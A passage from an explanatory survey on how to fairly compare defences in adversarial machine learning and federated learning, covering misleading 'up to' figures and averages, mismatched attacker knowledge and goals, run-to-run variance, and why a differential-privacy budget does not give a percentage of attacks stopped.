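| Trap-MID | 51% | 10% |

Negative label smoothing ranks first in the first column and third in the second, although the trained networks are the same in both. A survey based on the first column would therefore recommend a different defence from one based on the second.

### "Up to" figures and averages

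An "up to" figure gives only the best of a set of results. Across the fifteen results from Vijayan and colleagues, the median relative reduction is 35%, well below the advertised 50%. The best result also tends to improve as more tests are run, even if the defences do nothing. If fifteen useless defences each had a random measurement error with a standard deviation of 7 points, the best-scoring one would appear to lower attack accuracy by about 12 points on average.

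Averages over attacks can mislead for a different reason, since a real attacker can choose the attack that works best. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, ensemble adversarial training had an average accuracy of 24.6% across four attacks, but only 1.84% against DeepFool. Athalye and colleagues recommend going further and counting the most effective attack for each image. If one attack works on half of the images and a second works on the other half, each alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who tries both reduces it to zero.

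An average over defences can also obscure whether a particular defence blocked an attack or failed completely. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2025) reports average success rates from 26.6% to 73.3% for seven data poisoning attacks on MNIST. These averages also combine results from different training conditions. With data spread evenly among the clients, one attack had an average success rate of 15.2% when they trained with the FedSGD algorithm and 74.6% when they used FedOpt.

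### What two figures need to have in common

Ranking gradient masking, adversarial training and differential privacy by percentage would require an experiment that tested all three against the same attack. No such experiment seems to exist, so a survey can only combine separate ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) tries to put attack budgets and measures on a common scale where possible, and footnotes its tables where the measures differed. It also recommends reporting clean and robust accuracy under equal budgets, and stating any limits on queries or computation.

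Success rates are comparable only if the attackers had the same goal. On ImageNet, Athalye and colleagues tried to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. A 40% success rate at producing a chosen class could therefore come from a stronger attack than a 60% success rate at causing any error. The rule for counting successes can also change the result. Against stochastic activation pruning, their attack left 0% accuracy under the usual rule. When they required the classifier to be wrong ten times out of ten, accuracy may have been higher, but it was still below 10%.

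Many papers on gradient inversion don't report a success rate. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that its defence lowered SSIM to 0.0256 under one attack, while test accuracy fell only from 91.21% to 90.30%. An average SSIM can't be converted into a percentage of images protected. Ten reconstructions with an average of 0.1 might all be unrecognisable, or nine might be noise and the tenth a perfect copy. A researcher with the individual scores could choose a threshold and count the successes, but the percentage would depend on the threshold.

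A fair comparison of two defences also requires attackers with the same knowledge. Athalye and colleagues list the details a defender might reveal or keep secret, including the weights, the training data, the random choices made at test time and whether the attacker can send queries. The comparison between Guo and colleagues' defences and ensemble adversarial training does not meet this requirement, as the paper acknowledges, because the attacker did not know about the image transformations. Each defence also needs its own adaptive attack, because using the same attack on two defences is unfair if it suits only one of them.

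Differences in the dataset and in the changes an attacker is allowed to make can reverse the ranking of two defences. In the summary by Athalye and colleagues, Defense-GAN has 55% accuracy under attack and adversarial training has 47%. Defense-GAN was tested on handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify than the CIFAR-10 photographs used to test adversarial training, and the two tests limited the attacker's changes in different ways.

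Papers should report clean accuracy alongside every success rate because less accurate models usually leak less, as the early-stopping experiments showed. A fair comparison would use models with similar clean accuracy, or show how protection changes as each defence lowers clean accuracy further.

Repeated runs show whether a difference is larger than chance. Vijayan and colleagues found that differential privacy lowered attack accuracy by 15.9 points on the FTE dataset, but the undefended accuracy had a standard deviation of 16.1 points between runs. If the runs were independent, averaging five of them leaves a standard error of about 7 points in the baseline alone. Results from a small number of trials are also uncertain. Geiping and colleagues saw no successful attacks in 20 trials of one defence, but an attack that succeeds 14% of the time would produce that result about one time in twenty.

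### Why ε does not give a percentage of attacks stopped

To calculate the percentage of attacks that a defence stops, a researcher needs the attack success rates with and without the defence. The privacy budget determines neither rate. At best, it sets an upper limit on the success rate with the defence, and that limit depends on what the attacker could have guessed beforehand.

Suppose differential privacy guarantees that a particular attack succeeds at most 8% of the time. If the attack succeeds 80% of the time against an ordinary model, differential privacy must stop at least 90% of those successes, but if it succeeds only 8% of the time, the guarantee doesn't require differential privacy to stop any.

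Better attacks can also recover more at the same noise level. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 8,551 training examples with several levels of gradient noise and calculated a privacy budget (ε) for each. Their GRAB attack recovered more text than its predecessors at almost every noise level they tested, so it would have made a table that assigned one percentage to each ε out of date. An attacker can also check whether a client is adding noise by comparing the length of its gradient with that of a gradient from a dummy record.

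*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, similarly concludes that choosing ε is not enough without understanding the model's architecture, the data's distribution and the attacker's goal. It cites work in which DP-SGD made model inversion much less accurate but did not eliminate leakage. Most of the studies it reviewed tested a narrow set of attacks, usually membership inference, and overlooked others such as poisoning during training. The success rates in those studies therefore can't be used to estimate how well the same ε would protect a medical model from poisoned records.
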